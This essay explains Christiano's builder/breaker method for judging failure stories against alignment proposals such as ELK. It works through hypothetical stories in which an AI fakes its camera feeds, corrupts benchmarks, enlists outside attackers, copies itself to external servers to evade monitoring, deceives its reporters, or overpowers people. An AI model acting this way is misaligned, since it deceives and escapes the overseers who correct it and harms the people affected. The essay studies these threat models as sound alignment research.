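# What counts as a plausible failure story against an AI alignment proposal

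## The research loop: proposing a training method and telling how it fails

AI alignment is the part of AI research that tries to get AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. Most of the work is experimental. Researchers train a model, look for bad behaviour, change something and train again. This approach is limited when the worry is about systems far more capable than today's, so some researchers work on paper. One person proposes a way of training an AI, called a training strategy or a proposal. Another tells a failure story, an account of what model the strategy could produce and how that model would cause a disaster. If the story is plausible, they drop the proposal and look for another.

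Paul Christiano, who ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before moving to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described this research loop in 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021) calls the two roles the builder and the breaker and works through several rounds between them. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including facts that its human trainers cannot check themselves.

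Researchers usually can't test a failure story, because the AI it describes does not exist. They therefore need a standard for judging whether a story is plausible enough to rule out a proposal.

### What training settles and what it leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. To train one, developers choose a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs fall from the outputs they want on a set of examples. Then they change the parameters little by little so that the loss goes down. The usual procedure is gradient descent. At each step a computer works out the gradient, that is, how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

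θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. In practice, developers estimate the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. No one specifies what the network should compute on the way to its outputs.

So the loss cannot distinguish two networks that give the same outputs on every training example. For example, if the only training examples are x = 0, 1 and 2, the functions f(x) = x and g(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) can both fit them with zero loss, but at x = 3 the first gives 3 and the second gives 9. Which function training produces then depends on the network's architecture, its starting parameters, and any regularizer, which is a penalty developers add to favour one kind of model among those that fit the data equally well. A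 model's generalisation is what it does on inputs unlike its training examples.

These other influences rule out many failure stories. Christiano and colleagues don't worry about a model that answers every question correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because they think realistic regularisation would get rid of it. They don't have the same confidence about less contrived models. Their main example is a pair of models, one that answers honestly and one that answers as a human observer would, which agree wherever the humans are right. The two have identical loss, and it is not obvious which of them gradient descent would find. For ARC's purposes, that uncertainty is enough to reject the training strategy.

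Models have grown since 2021 and developers have learned more about training them, but Christiano (2026) thinks this gap remains. In *Returning to ARC*, written when he rejoined the organisation as its executive director, he says developers still have "only very crude tools to control how models generalize", and that if they are unlucky with generalisation they may not have many ways to fix it.

### Two ways for a proposal to lose

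Christiano's loop targets what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it, rather than ordinary errors such as a wrong answer or a misread instruction. He describes this as an extreme and somewhat strange way to fail. If he wrote some code and it ended up searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he would conclude that he had made an avoidable design mistake, much as one would with badly insecure software. He therefore hopes that good design can prevent egregious misalignment whatever the facts about neural networks turn out to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, objected strongly to the word "strange". He thinks this behaviour is the default result of optimising hard for almost anything, and that nobody can yet write code that avoids it. The two agree that naive training schemes would fail,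 but disagree about how much that should count against the chance of finding a better one.

The other way a proposal can fail is by being uncompetitive. Anyone can avoid a misaligned AI by not building one, or by building one too weak to do harm, and if those answers counted, there would be little left to solve. So Christiano starts from an unaligned benchmark, the AI a developer would build if they ignored safety, and asks for a safe version that is competitive with it. The further the safe version falls short, the stronger the pressure on everyone to abandon it and risk using the unaligned one.

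For ELK, Christiano and colleagues compare a proposed solution with a benchmark made up of an architecture, a loss function and an optimisation algorithm that picks the parameters. A solution may change the architecture and the training procedure, but training must use a similar amount of computation, the finished model must run in similar time, and its loss on the original task must be similar when nobody is asking it questions. Ideally, the extra computation grows more slowly than the benchmark's own. How small the overhead must be remains open, and Christiano expects experiments to matter here, since an argument on paper may show that the overhead is bounded without showing whether the safe model needs 1.01 times as much computation or 101 times as much.

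A proposal is ruled out if anyone can tell a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment or is uncompetitive. Some researchers would relax the second condition. In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano said he was really scared of a world with a significant tension between safe and competitive AI. Others, he said, think it acceptable for aligned systems to be a little slower or dumber, because people do not want to destroy the world and will hold off on deploying the dangerous ones. Researchers who take that view can keep some proposals that Christiano has to reject.

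### The loop

In his research, Christiano alternates between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. He described more steps in his interview with Filan. He begins with all the techniques currently available and tries to imagine a situation in which an AI would try to kill everyone despite them. He strips the story down to the simplest conditions that still lead to the disaster, then tries to design an algorithm that works in that one case, ignoring every other. If he succeeds, he looks over all the cases collected so far and asks whether a single algorithm could do the right thing in all of them, a step he called mostly a formality at that stage. Then he looks for a new case.

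He told Filan that his stories usually include simple pseudocode (a program in outline) for what the neural network might be computing, sometimes with question marks where details are missing. He also describes a simple world, with its laws of physics and actors, in which that program does well. Finally, he adds an assumption about training that is consistent with everything known, very often that SGD could find the simplest program that reaches a given loss. In one such story, the program runs through possible actions until it finds one that it predicts will put smiling human faces on camera. The easiest way to do so in that world is to kill everyone and hold pictures of smiles in front of the lens.

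A reply to a failure story has a similar form. It describes a better program that training might have produced, such as one that outputs everything it has worked out about the world, including that the humans are dead. It also gives an objective to minimise by gradient descent, in the hope that training will produce the better program instead of the bad one.

Christiano's own proposals had gone through this loop several times by 2021. He started with human feedback, in which people rate predicted videos of the future and the AI searches for plans whose videos would get high ratings. That fails in a story much like the one about the smiles. A natural repair is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences of a plan the raters would have missed. But suppose the AI has learned, by gradient descent over a huge amount of video, a model of the world good enough to predict what code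 is running on a computer that no camera can see inside, and suppose the work of finding that model cannot be split into pieces small enough for the assistants to do. If the developers refuse to use the model, their AI is uncompetitive. If they use it, the AI may find a plan in which the unseen computers hack the cameras, and neither the raters nor their assistants can tell. The next idea was to search only for models of the world that a human could understand. Christiano had a failure story against the simplest version of that as well, although he had to repair an inconsistency in his first telling of it.

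Computer scientists call this kind of search counterexample-guided. The aim is to show that some proposal survives every plausible story, which is hard to do directly because it means considering every story at once. The method instead keeps a finite list of stories, looks for a proposal that survives all of them, then looks for a new story that breaks that proposal and adds it to the list. Each step is much easier than the whole problem. Automatic program writing uses the same method, with a checker to confirm that each counterexample really does break the candidate program. Christiano's version has no such checker, so a person has to decide whether the story holds.

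One accepted failure story is enough to reject a proposal, but however many attempts to find one fail, the next might still succeed. This is much of the method's appeal to someone who wants to discard bad ideas quickly. Christiano and colleagues think that one real experiment on a single strategy takes as long as working through many strategies on paper.

### Builder and breaker

The ELK report turns the loop into a game with five steps. One researcher can play it alone by switching sides. The builder tries to train a reporter, an added part of the model that answers questions about what is going on.

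1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail. This is a hypothetical world, with details supplied only where they bear on the result, chiefly how the AI makes its predictions and how the humans label the training data.
3. The builder describes the reporter they hope training will produce in that test case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
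5. The builder may argue that the scenario is implausible. They can ask the breaker to specify more details and then point out inconsistencies, or argue that in this scenario the strategy would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument at step 5, the breaker has to find a new counterexample, and play returns to step 2. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy, though in practice the builder can often revise step 3 first, perhaps by borrowing an idea from the breaker's bad reporter.

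Early in the game, a builder may offer only a general idea, such as training on nothing but the examples that people feel confident about, and the breaker tries to defeat every strategy that could grow out of it. If the breaker can't, the builder fills in details, which makes the breaker's job easier by providing something definite to attack. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a later post by Abram Demski, describes this as a natural "early game" of informal plans and objections that leads to a formal "late game". The ELK report rarely reaches the late game. Its rule is that either side should always be able to become more precise on request, just as a mathematician may leave a proof informal, expecting that someone could formalise it. When a vague counterexample resists being made precise, the report takes that as a sign of trusting intuition too far.

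The right to demand detail is the builder's main protection. For example, the report models human learning as changes to a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The builder may object that this simplification leaves out an important property of human learning and demand a test case that includes it. But this protection has limits. One of the breaker's later stories assumes that gradient descent can learn things that people doing science could not learn with similar resources. The builder could defeat this story with a good argument that groups of scientists can learn anything gradient descent can. The report finds no way for the builder to make that argument, or to catch out a breaker who answers "no" each time the builder asks whether people could learn the fact by some particular route.

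When ARC announced the report, it invited questions throughout December, however basic or confused, and said it wanted readers to understand how it evaluates progress well enough to start doing the same work. Some people adopted the method. *An exercise to build intuitions on agi risk* recommends alternating a "builder step" and a "breaker step" to get a feel for which approaches to alignment are promising.

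### How the game can end

Christiano and his colleagues hope for one of two results. In the better one, the builder arrives at a precise proposal and the breaker, after trying hard, cannot tell any failure story about it. Christiano expects the case for safety to rest on convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break the proposal, not on a proof. Researchers would then write and debug code, collect data and measure costs, and their experiments may still reveal failures that nobody foresaw. He thinks this practical stage would take orders of magnitude more effort than the theory.

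The alternative is a hard case: a simple situation in which every proposal anyone can think of fails, and which undermines the feeling that the problem ought to be solvable. Christiano counts finding one as a kind of victory too. When all his algorithms look doomed, he adds detail to their failure stories to check whether any contradicts something he knows about the world. If none does, he tries to merge them into a single story about why alignment might be impossible. That story could at least show which extra assumption about the world a working method would need.

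His forecasts in 2021 were somewhat optimistic. He put the chance of finding a strategy that looks like it works at 25 to 50 percent, and the ELK report gives his chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case as perhaps 50 percent. He told Filan that he expected the method to end with an algorithm nobody could fault, though many colleagues expected him to go round in circles until he gave up. He also said he would probably know by the end of 2022 if the work was going nowhere. After the related work of 2022, a reader's review posted under ARC's announcement still described ELK as an open problem.

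Either ending would be only as reliable as the breaker's standards for a plausible failure story. If breakers dismiss too many stories as far-fetched, a proposal can survive the loop and still fail in practice. If they accept too many, the hard case that seems to show alignment is impossible may describe a situation that could never arise.

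## What makes a failure story plausible

Christiano has stated the breaker's standard in two ways. When he explains why he isn't satisfied with training by human feedback alone, he calls the failure story plausible because he sees nothing in it that contradicts what he knows about the real world. Later, in a discussion with Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, he says a story is plausible if and only if "there is a plausible way to fill in all the details".

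### The definition and its circularity

The second statement defines "plausible" in terms of itself. Suppose a breaker claims that an AI will hack the cameras that watch it. By Christiano's rule, this is plausible if some more detailed version is, such as one where the AI changes a configuration file to let an attacker in. That version is plausible if a still more detailed one is, and so on. A fully detailed story has nothing left to fill in, so the rule reduces to the claim that the story is plausible if it is plausible.

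The word would have no content if Christiano had not also said what the details must agree with. In the same discussion he asks for some way to fill in the rest of a story that is consistent with everything he knows about the world. With consistency as the test for a finished story, the circle disappears:

plausible(S) ⟺ some complete story W contains S and contradicts nothing in K

S is the story as the breaker tells it, W is a version of that story with every detail specified, and K is what the person judging the story knows about the world and about training.

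Nobody writes out a W in full, because it would have to specify every parameter in the network and a good deal about the world around it. So a breaker has to decide whether a W exists without having one. Christiano usually fills in details until he is fairly convinced that the rest could be filled in too. Sometimes he has an argument instead, for example that a big enough model could certainly compute some quantity the story needs. Sometimes, he admits, he is convinced only for heuristic reasons.

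This definition favours the breaker. One consistent version is enough to make a story plausible, so a builder who finds a contradiction in one version has ruled out only that version, and the breaker can propose another. To rule out the story entirely, the builder needs an argument that covers every way of filling in the details.

Cohen and Hutter would put more of the burden of proof on the person telling the story. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they explain why they think six arguments that training an AI to imitate humans could lead to human extinction are wrong, including one Christiano made in 2016. Such training aims to produce an AI that nobody can tell from a human, which they consider a fundamentally safe target, so they want anyone who predicts disaster to take extreme care in establishing that every step is plausible. A story with one step that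 nobody can support or refute would pass Christiano's test but fail theirs.

Adding detail can never make a story more likely, but it can make a breaker more confident that the story is plausible. If a breaker adds ten details, each with an even chance of being right given the ones before it, the detailed story is 1/1,024 as likely as the original. But if it still contradicts nothing, the breaker has better grounds than before for thinking that a W exists. The vague story is then plausible because a very improbable version of it is consistent. Christiano says one could start from the trivial story that the algorithm didn't work and then something bad happened, and treat the search for stories as a way to find out whether that story is plausible.

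K varies from person to person and changes over time. Someone who could prove which of two networks gradient descent finds would reject some stories that Christiano has to accept, and someone who knew nothing about training would have to accept almost any story. Whether a story is plausible therefore depends partly on how much the judge knows about training. This suits Christiano's purpose, because he wants strategies that work however the facts about neural networks turn out.

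Two failure stories can each be plausible even if they could not both be true of the same world. ARC's call for contest entries, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, allows for this. It defines a counterexample as a concrete "way the world could be" in which a strategy fails, and it lists features of the world that defeated earlier proposals. A new proposal should work when all of those features are present, or include an argument that some of them are impossible or cannot occur together. Similarly, when Christiano tries to merge his failure stories into one account of why alignment might be impossible, he has to check that the merged story is consistent, because consistent stories can become inconsistent when combined.

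### Possible, likely and realistic

A plausible story has to be more than logically possible. A model that says "banana" in 2022 is logically possible, but Christiano and colleagues set that story aside because of what they believe about training. Yet they also use a weaker test, which the banana story would pass, when they defend one of their own test cases, a predictive model that reasons with a Bayes net. They call Bayes nets a plausible way of reasoning about at least some parts of the world, but they also argue that a strategy is not allowed to fail in this case, however unlikely it is, because the case is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible.

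The difference probably comes from what the breaker claims. The Bayes net is a guess about how a model works inside, and researchers know so little about this that little besides logic and physics can rule it out. The banana story is a claim about which of many models training will select, which they know a bit more about.

A plausible story also doesn't have to be likely. Christiano thinks it pretty likely that an AI trained on human feedback would eventually fake its own video, but he is far from certain and says it might take a long time. His verdict doesn't depend on this estimate, and the story would still have counted against human feedback if he had put the chance at one in a hundred. Christiano and colleagues compare their method with the methodology of foreseeable difficulties, which Yudkowsky described in 2015, and say they are more open than he is to "weird" counterexamples, which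 seem plausible but unlikely.

Plausible is harder to separate from realistic. Christiano's stories contain networks that simulate physics at a low level or deduce conclusions from a list of axioms, and he concedes that a neural network would not learn such things in practice. If he knows that, it belongs in K, so the stories contradict K and should fail his own definition of plausible.

He answers that the simple network stands in for a messier one. He expects powerful models to take many steps that resemble logical deduction, Bayesian updating (revising probabilities as evidence comes in) or modelling physics at some level of abstraction. If a training strategy fails on a network that does only one of these things, he doubts that it will work on a network that does all of them. He has not seen a strategy that works only if the network is complex. A bigger and messier network is more likely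 to have some part with a convenient property, such as a few neurons that people can easily understand, but it is less likely to have that property in every part. He does require the simple network to be capable, so a breaker cannot win with a story about a model too weak to understand roughly what people want.

Christiano and colleagues make much the same case for the Bayes net. They think a realistic predictive model would probably use something like Bayes net inference among its other methods, and that its messiness would not make honest answers easier to get. They allow that messiness might change the size at which a method starts to fail. In their caricature, a method works as long as the Bayes net has fewer than 10⁹ parameters. For a messy AI, the same method might keep working up to 10¹² parameters, because most of those parameters do not specify a single unified model.

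A breaker who tells a failure story about a toy network is claiming that some realistic W has the same flaw, and nobody checks that claim directly. This seems a reasonable assumption when the strategy treats the network as a black box. It is less reasonable when the strategy relies on a regularity that experimenters have found in real networks, since the toy network might lack it.

### Human feedback and the faked video

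Christiano had already described the human-feedback AI in 2018. It observes the world through its sensors, in the later version a set of cameras, and acts on what it sees. Its developers train three systems in parallel:

- A generative model learns to predict what the AI will observe after a given sequence of actions.
- A reward model learns to predict the scores people give when they look at such sequences. The developers show people the sequences that look most promising to the system.
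- A policy, which suggests actions, and a value function, which estimates how well things are going, learn roughly as they do in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The AI searches ahead through possible futures, and these two networks learn to anticipate what the search will find.

When the AI is in use, it searches for the actions whose predicted results would get the highest scores. The failure story has four steps:

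1. The generative model becomes a better guide to reality than the people giving the scores.
2. Some plans gain influence over the world in ways that the generative model represents plainly and that people would not notice or understand.
3. The AI could use that influence to hack its cameras, so that they show people a convincing fiction.
4. The fiction can look much better than any future the AI could really bring about, so the search picks a plan that covertly gathers resources and uses them to create it.

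The story only works if faking the sensor readings scores higher than every honest plan. Christiano expects this because sensor readings are far less constrained than the world itself. Making the world good takes a great deal of work, but a doctored video feed can show anything. The AI doesn't have to want to deceive anyone, because it ranks plans by their predicted scores. The computing power its developers use for search therefore also goes into finding covert ways to corrupt the cameras.

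A builder could object to the second step by proposing that people watch the AI's actions as well as the video. That works while people can follow the actions in detail, but not once the plans become complicated. Even a human-level AI would have many ways to evade this monitoring. It could work with an outside attacker who quietly corrupts a sensor, or copy itself to an external server and let the copy organise the attack.

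Another idea is to have people rate whether humans are still in control of a future, instead of how good it looks. But raters can see only whether humans appear to be in control, so the AI scores just as well if it keeps real control for itself and maintains that appearance. The raters could look further ahead, to when the humans try to use their control, and check whether they get what they want. But they would then have to judge whether a complicated world in the far future is a good one, and Christiano thinks this is unworkable too.

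Neither attack on the story reveals a contradiction, so Christiano next makes it more concrete. Perhaps the AI sets some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole nobody understands, and sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. If the AI's job is to design a new computing cluster, the attacker might corrupt the benchmarks that the developers use to estimate the cluster's performance, which raises the AI's score. Even if the developers spent a tenth of their budget on people to evaluate the current planner's proposals, it is hard to see how that would help, since the evaluators would be looking at an ordinary email and good results. Christiano finds it useful to add this kind of detail because it can show that a story makes no sense, or that it implies something odd about the world that researchers might want to rule out by assumption. Here it reveals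 neither problem.

Shah's summary of the same objection uses an example that doesn't involve a camera. An AI trained on human feedback might write a well-researched report on whether fetuses are moral patients, and people would approve of it without knowing that the AI wrote it because it had calculated that the report would increase partisanship and lead to civil war. Making every camera tamper-proof would address Christiano's version of the objection but not Shah's.

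### Imitative generalization and the simulated atoms

Christiano's second story is much stranger, and its first version turned out to be self-contradictory. It describes how imitative generalization, a proposal for getting a network to learn from data as a person would, could fail.

Image recognition gives a simple example. Suppose that in every labelled photograph of a husky, the dog is standing on snow. The rule "lots of white pixels at the bottom means husky" fits these photographs as well as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", and an ordinary network may well learn the first. Most people would think the second far more sensible. Imitative generalization brings that judgement into training by searching for a set of instructions, z, that does well on this score:

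score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P(z) is how probable a person finds the instructions before seeing any data. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is how probable a person who accepted the instructions would find the correct label yᵢ for photograph xᵢ. Networks learn to imitate both judgements, so people do not have to make every one. When the search finishes, people use the winning z to label new photographs, including huskies on grass.

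For an AI that predicts video, z is a model of the world, and the thing to predict is the next pixel. Christiano hoped that people could use the winning model to predict the video and also to work out whether someone had hacked the camera. Then he told this story:

1. The best model of the world is extremely low-level. It describes everything in terms of things like atoms, and it predicts human behaviour by simulating the atoms that humans consist of.
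2. There is an easy way to read the video data off the simulation, perhaps by reading the bits out of the simulated computer. The model includes this procedure and nothing else that links atoms to everyday things.
3. People need all the low-level facts to predict the video, so those facts must be in z. They don't need any statement, B, about how the atoms relate to things people care about, such as which arrangements of atoms make up a working camera.
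4. The search therefore leaves B out, and people end up with a model that predicts every pixel and cannot help them tell whether the camera shows the truth.

The move from the third step to the fourth follows from the score. Adding B does nothing for the predictions, so the second term stays the same, and the first term can only fall:

score(z and B) − score(z) = log P(B | z) ≤ 0

If people thought B had a one in a thousand chance of being true given the rest of the model, adding it would lower the score by about 6.9 (using natural logarithms).

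After a little inspection, Christiano found that this story was impossible, so the builder had won for the moment. The simulated world includes the computer, and a computer cannot simulate its own atoms in detail because tracking one atom takes far more than one atom's worth of hardware.

Christiano then repaired the story. Any AI has to treat parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its model could still be lower-level than the one people use or, more realistically, simpler than a model of atoms and alien to people. The third and fourth steps still follow, because they only need a model that predicts the video without using human concepts. The builder had refuted the claim that the AI models individual atoms, which the story didn't need.

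Christiano thinks the repaired story could probably happen, though he allows that more detail might reveal another contradiction. He claims only that the story breaks the most obvious versions of imitative generalization, and he sees many ways one might try to fix them.

He included such an exotic story partly to show how far he will stretch the word "plausible". He finds it extremely difficult to tell stories that are both completely concrete and realistic, so he expects them to feel strange as he adds detail. He doesn't mind this unless a story contradicts a clear assumption about reality that people might want to rely on. A builder who objects that a story is unrealistic should therefore say which assumption it breaks and why an AI would be safe if that assumption holds.

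### How much detail is enough

Shah strongly favors having a definite algorithm in mind, which he finds more productive than reasoning from only the assumption that an AI is superintelligent. But he objects that the same core worry is behind all the failure stories, namely that developers cannot fully control what patterns of thought an algorithm learns or how those patterns behave in new circumstances. He thought the breaker in the game could raise that worry against any proposal.

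Christiano replied that this wasn't quite a story. A story describes how something bad happens, so it has to end with the bad thing happening. Shah then filled in his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI can take a wide range of actions, so its developers cannot count on it being unable to do harm.
2. An alignment algorithm constrains how the AI thinks, to make it safe while leaving it useful enough to compete.
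3. However carefully the designers think, there will be some plausible circumstance, C, that they did not consider. This is true even of people with AI assistants, since their capacity is still finite.
4. Nobody has tested the constraints in C, so one of them may misfire there and the AI may do something unsafe.
5. Only a proof that the constraints never misfire, whatever the circumstances, would rule this out, and such a proof seems nearly impossible to get.

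A breaker can say of any algorithm that the designers failed to consider some circumstance C, and that the model learned a heuristic H, which works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in C. Then C occurs in the real world and the model fails. Shah did not claim that this was probable, and he granted that he usually couldn't say what C and H were, since the designers could presumably think of anything he could. But there seemed to be some way to fill in the details consistently with everything he knew, and that was Christiano's bar. If this story counts as plausible, it defeats every proposal and the game has no point.

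Christiano said he basically starts with a story like Shah's. He then asks what about H and C makes the model kill people. He usually begins by describing the kind of model that training produced, which must do well on the training data and plausibly kill people in some situation outside it. Next he looks for flaws in the story. If another model does even better on the training data, or is easier for gradient descent to find, the claim that training produced the dangerous one becomes doubtful. If the story survives, he adds more detail and tests it again.

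One of his 2018 worries about the human-feedback AI is an example of Shah's template filled in. H is a learned model of human approval that is accurate on everything it met in training but wrongly gives very high scores to some strange observations. Developers can usually correct such errors by collecting people's scores for those observations and training on them. If the errors are very hard to fix, the developers may instead keep making it harder for the AI to tamper with what it observes, until it can do so only by physically overpowering them. That situation is C, and pursuing H there leads the AI to kill people because it has to overpower them to get the highest scores.

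Shah's five premises support the conclusion that a model will sometimes do the wrong thing in unfamiliar circumstances, perhaps something unsafe, but they give no reason to expect that it will deceive people and resist correction. His comparisons with human thinking have the same gap. People had to learn new ways of thinking when COVID-19 arrived, and a person suddenly moved to a universe with different physics would die at once, but neither case involves treachery. His remaining example comes closer, since some people would press a button that put everyone into permanent artificial pleasure, and others would find that abhorrent.

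Asking for the mechanism still doesn't fix the definition. A breaker in Shah's position can reply that some H exists which leads to disaster in C, and the builder can refute this only with an argument that covers every possible H. Christiano does not claim to have one. He says that trivial stories, in which the algorithm fails and everyone dies, are "certainly plausible". He also rejects the opposite extreme of requiring the breaker to specify the whole model, because a network may have a billion parameters, and working out their values could take far more than a billion steps.

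His actual practice lies in between. He may ask for more detail on any part of the story, but only a limited number of times before he has to admit that it seems plausible enough. He does not specify the limit. In effect, he rejects a proposal when a story against it survives these challenges, and he uses the formal definition only to decide what to look for in them.

In the ELK game, either side must be able to become more precise on request. This rule deals with Shah's template more directly, although Christiano and colleagues did not write it as a reply to him. Shah's breaker can't become more precise, because the story depends on C being something nobody has thought of. Once the breaker names C, the designers can take it into account, and the breaker has to show that the strategy fails in C anyway. A breaker who can show that has an ordinary counterexample and no longer needs the template.

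There may be failures that nobody can describe in advance, and the precision rule stops a breaker from using these against any proposal. But they threaten all proposals about equally, so they would be little help in choosing between them. Christiano allows that experiments could still turn up such failures, though he thinks it more realistic that experiments would show places where the picture on paper doesn't quite match reality.

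An appendix to the same report shows how detailed a breaker's story can be. Its entire world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The people in this world cannot see individual cells, only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They explain these numbers in terms of objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. The AI's predictive model tracks the individual cells. Christiano and colleagues write a short program that answers questions honestly by looking for the pattern of cells that corresponds to an object, and another that answers as the people would. The honest program must store every cell in the pattern. The other stores only how the objects behave, and Christiano and colleagues assume that this information grows more slowly as the objects get larger. For large enough objects, the honest program may be the more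 complicated of the two, so training that favours simplicity could produce the one that answers as the people would.

Even this falls well short of a complete W. Several functions contain only a comment on what they should return. Another starts from the AI's beliefs instead of the humans', a mistake that anyone who ran the code would probably have noticed. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, which depends only on how the two programs grow. It therefore seems better to stop when no remaining detail could change the result than after a fixed number of challenges. Christiano and colleagues do this when they leave out who is president in 2024. But someone still has to judge which details could matter, and the first version of the atom story looked complete until Christiano noticed the computer inside it.

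### Who can apply the criterion

Shah ended the exchange by saying that he and Christiano did not really disagree. Both said the method needs a fair amount of intuition and discretion, and Shah did not feel he could reproduce Christiano's intuitions, at least not yet. He added that he was describing his own ability, not judging how good the method is.

The exchange settles that a breaker must give a mechanism, and that a general worry about generalisation is only a starting point. It leaves open whether two careful breakers with the same knowledge would reach the same verdict. Shah had followed Christiano's work closely enough to summarise four rounds of it for his readers, but he still couldn't tell why Christiano accepted some stories and rejected Shah's. That is only one person's report, but it is evidence that the written criterion leaves out much of what Christiano uses to judge stories.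 Another reader, who admired Christiano's account of the method and recommended it ahead of the ELK report, also said that it takes judgement to decide what counts as a plausible failure story or a sufficiently precise algorithm.

Christiano accepts this weakness, and says the imprecision of the problem, including what counts as a plausible story, is a big reason to be more sceptical about alignment than about other theoretical problems. But he argues that other theorists also work from vague cases. A computer scientist looking for a graph that defeats an algorithm may begin with "two densely connected clusters with two edges in between them" and rarely needs to write out the whole graph. He concedes that the computer scientist's intuition is better grounded, because it is always possible to list every vertex and edge of a graph, whereas nobody can finish describing a world. He thinks that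 in practice this is usually a difference of degree. He adds that modern cryptography began with informal stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at formal definitions of security.

The comparison with cryptography is encouraging about where the method might end up, but it doesn't help anyone who has to apply it now. According to Christiano, breakers become skilled by repeatedly making vague stories precise and learning which ones survive. Once someone finds a contradiction, as with the computer that had to simulate itself, other people can check it. When no one finds one, they have only the breaker's sense that the search went on long enough. *Can we safely automate alignment research* draws a related distinction between research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods and the remaining conceptual research, and is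 more optimistic about handing the first kind to AI systems. Much of the breaker's work is conceptual research.

Comparing several breakers' verdicts on the same proposals and stories could show how much the verdicts depend on the individual. A reader of the ELK report suggested something similar, a tournament between builders and breakers, and was told that ARC was planning a narrower contest for ELK proposals only.

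## What the criterion excludes that worst-case analysis would not

Christiano describes his goal as solving alignment "in the worst case", but his criterion is looser than the precise one computer scientists mean by that phrase.

### A small algorithm and a bad graph

The minimum cut of a computer network, treated as a graph, is the smallest number of cables whose failure would disconnect some of the computers from the rest. A quick algorithm for estimating it counts the cables attached to each computer and returns the smallest count. Cutting all of that computer's cables always splits the network, so the estimate is never too low, and on large networks wired at random it is nearly always exactly right.

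A network might have two groups of five computers, with a cable between every pair in the same group and only two cables between the groups. Every computer has at least four cables, so the algorithm returns 4. But losing the two cables between the groups would split the network, so the right answer is 2. With groups of a hundred computers, the algorithm returns 99 and the right answer is still 2.

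Worst-case analysis judges an algorithm by its worst result over all inputs of a given size:

worst(n) = max { error(G) : G is a graph with n nodes }

Here error(G) is how far the algorithm's answer on graph G is from the right one. Theorists more often apply the same analysis to running time. One bad graph is enough to show that the algorithm can be badly wrong, so it doesn't matter how rarely the two-group network occurs.

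To defend an algorithm, one has to show that it works on every graph, which is often possible. For example, a slower algorithm picks one computer and, for each of the others, finds the fewest cables whose loss would separate the two. It returns the smallest of these numbers. In every graph, any split of the network separates the chosen computer from at least one other, so the algorithm cannot miss the split that cuts the fewest cables.

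Alignment researchers have more than one reason to borrow this standard. Christiano and colleagues fear that a strategy that works for human-level AI may break down soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to develop another. They also expect the worst case to be easier to work on, because it lets them use greatly simplified examples. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues that people often conflate the different reasons for assuming the worst. A comment on that post stresses the second reason, calling the worst case perhaps the second-simplest assumption possible, after assuming that the problem never comes up. The two reasons can lead to different verdicts, because someone who assumes the worst only for simplicity could accept a strategy that fails in one freak case, while someone who fears failure without warning might not.

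### The two standards in symbols

Let T be a training strategy and w a complete way the world could be, including how the network works inside and which network training produces. Let good(T, w) mean that using T in world w gives an AI that is competitive and not egregiously misaligned. Full worst-case analysis would then require:

∀w: good(T, w)

The symbol ∀ means "for every", so T must turn out well in every possible world. It's hard to see how any strategy could, because training involves random choices, and in some logically possible world those choices all happen to produce a treacherous network.

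Christiano's criterion is weaker because it ignores worlds that conflict with what people know. With K again standing for what the judge knows about the world and about training, the requirement becomes:

∀w: consistent(w, K) → good(T, w)

The arrow means "if … then". T must turn out well in every world consistent with K, and its results in other worlds don't matter.

The criterion is also weaker because nobody can examine every such world. Researchers have only the failure stories that someone has thought of. If F is the set of those stories, the test they can apply is:

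∀S ∈ F: plausible(S) → ¬breaks(S, T)

The symbol ∈ means "in" and ¬ means "not". T must not fail in any plausible story S that anyone has come up with. F grows as people think of more stories, so a strategy can pass this test one year and fail it the next. K grows too, so a strategy that failed can later pass if researchers learn something that rules out the story against it.

A strategy that meets the full worst-case standard also meets the one restricted to K. But it is guaranteed to pass the test on known stories only if people judge plausibility correctly. If Christiano had missed the contradiction in his first story about simulated atoms, he would have counted an impossible story against a proposal. So in the practical test, breakers can miss a real failure or accept one that could never happen.

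Computer scientists don't have this problem with graphs. The bad network above has only 10 computers and 22 cables, so anyone can list them all, run the algorithm and confirm that it returns 4. Nobody can write out a story about the world in full, though Christiano thinks breakers can usually be exact about the parts that matter. For example, if a story involves a neural network that reasons by logical deduction, the breaker may be able to specify its formal language, the order in which it tries inferences, and why that leads to misalignment in a toy scenario. It is harder to specify exactly why training would produce such a network.

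When asked how he knows a failure story is compelling enough to send him back to designing algorithms, Christiano said he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible", which he called a pretty low bar. This makes his criterion closer to full worst-case analysis than the word "plausible" might suggest.

Another reader tried to place the criterion on a scale of five attitudes to safety:

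1. Developers are satisfied once they can tell a story about how their scheme works.
2. They try hard to think of failures, and stop when failure no longer seems the most likely outcome.
3. They stop only when they can't think of a plausible failure. The reader took this to be Christiano's position.
4. They stop only when they can't think of a logically and physically possible failure.
5. They also want a written argument that the scheme won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

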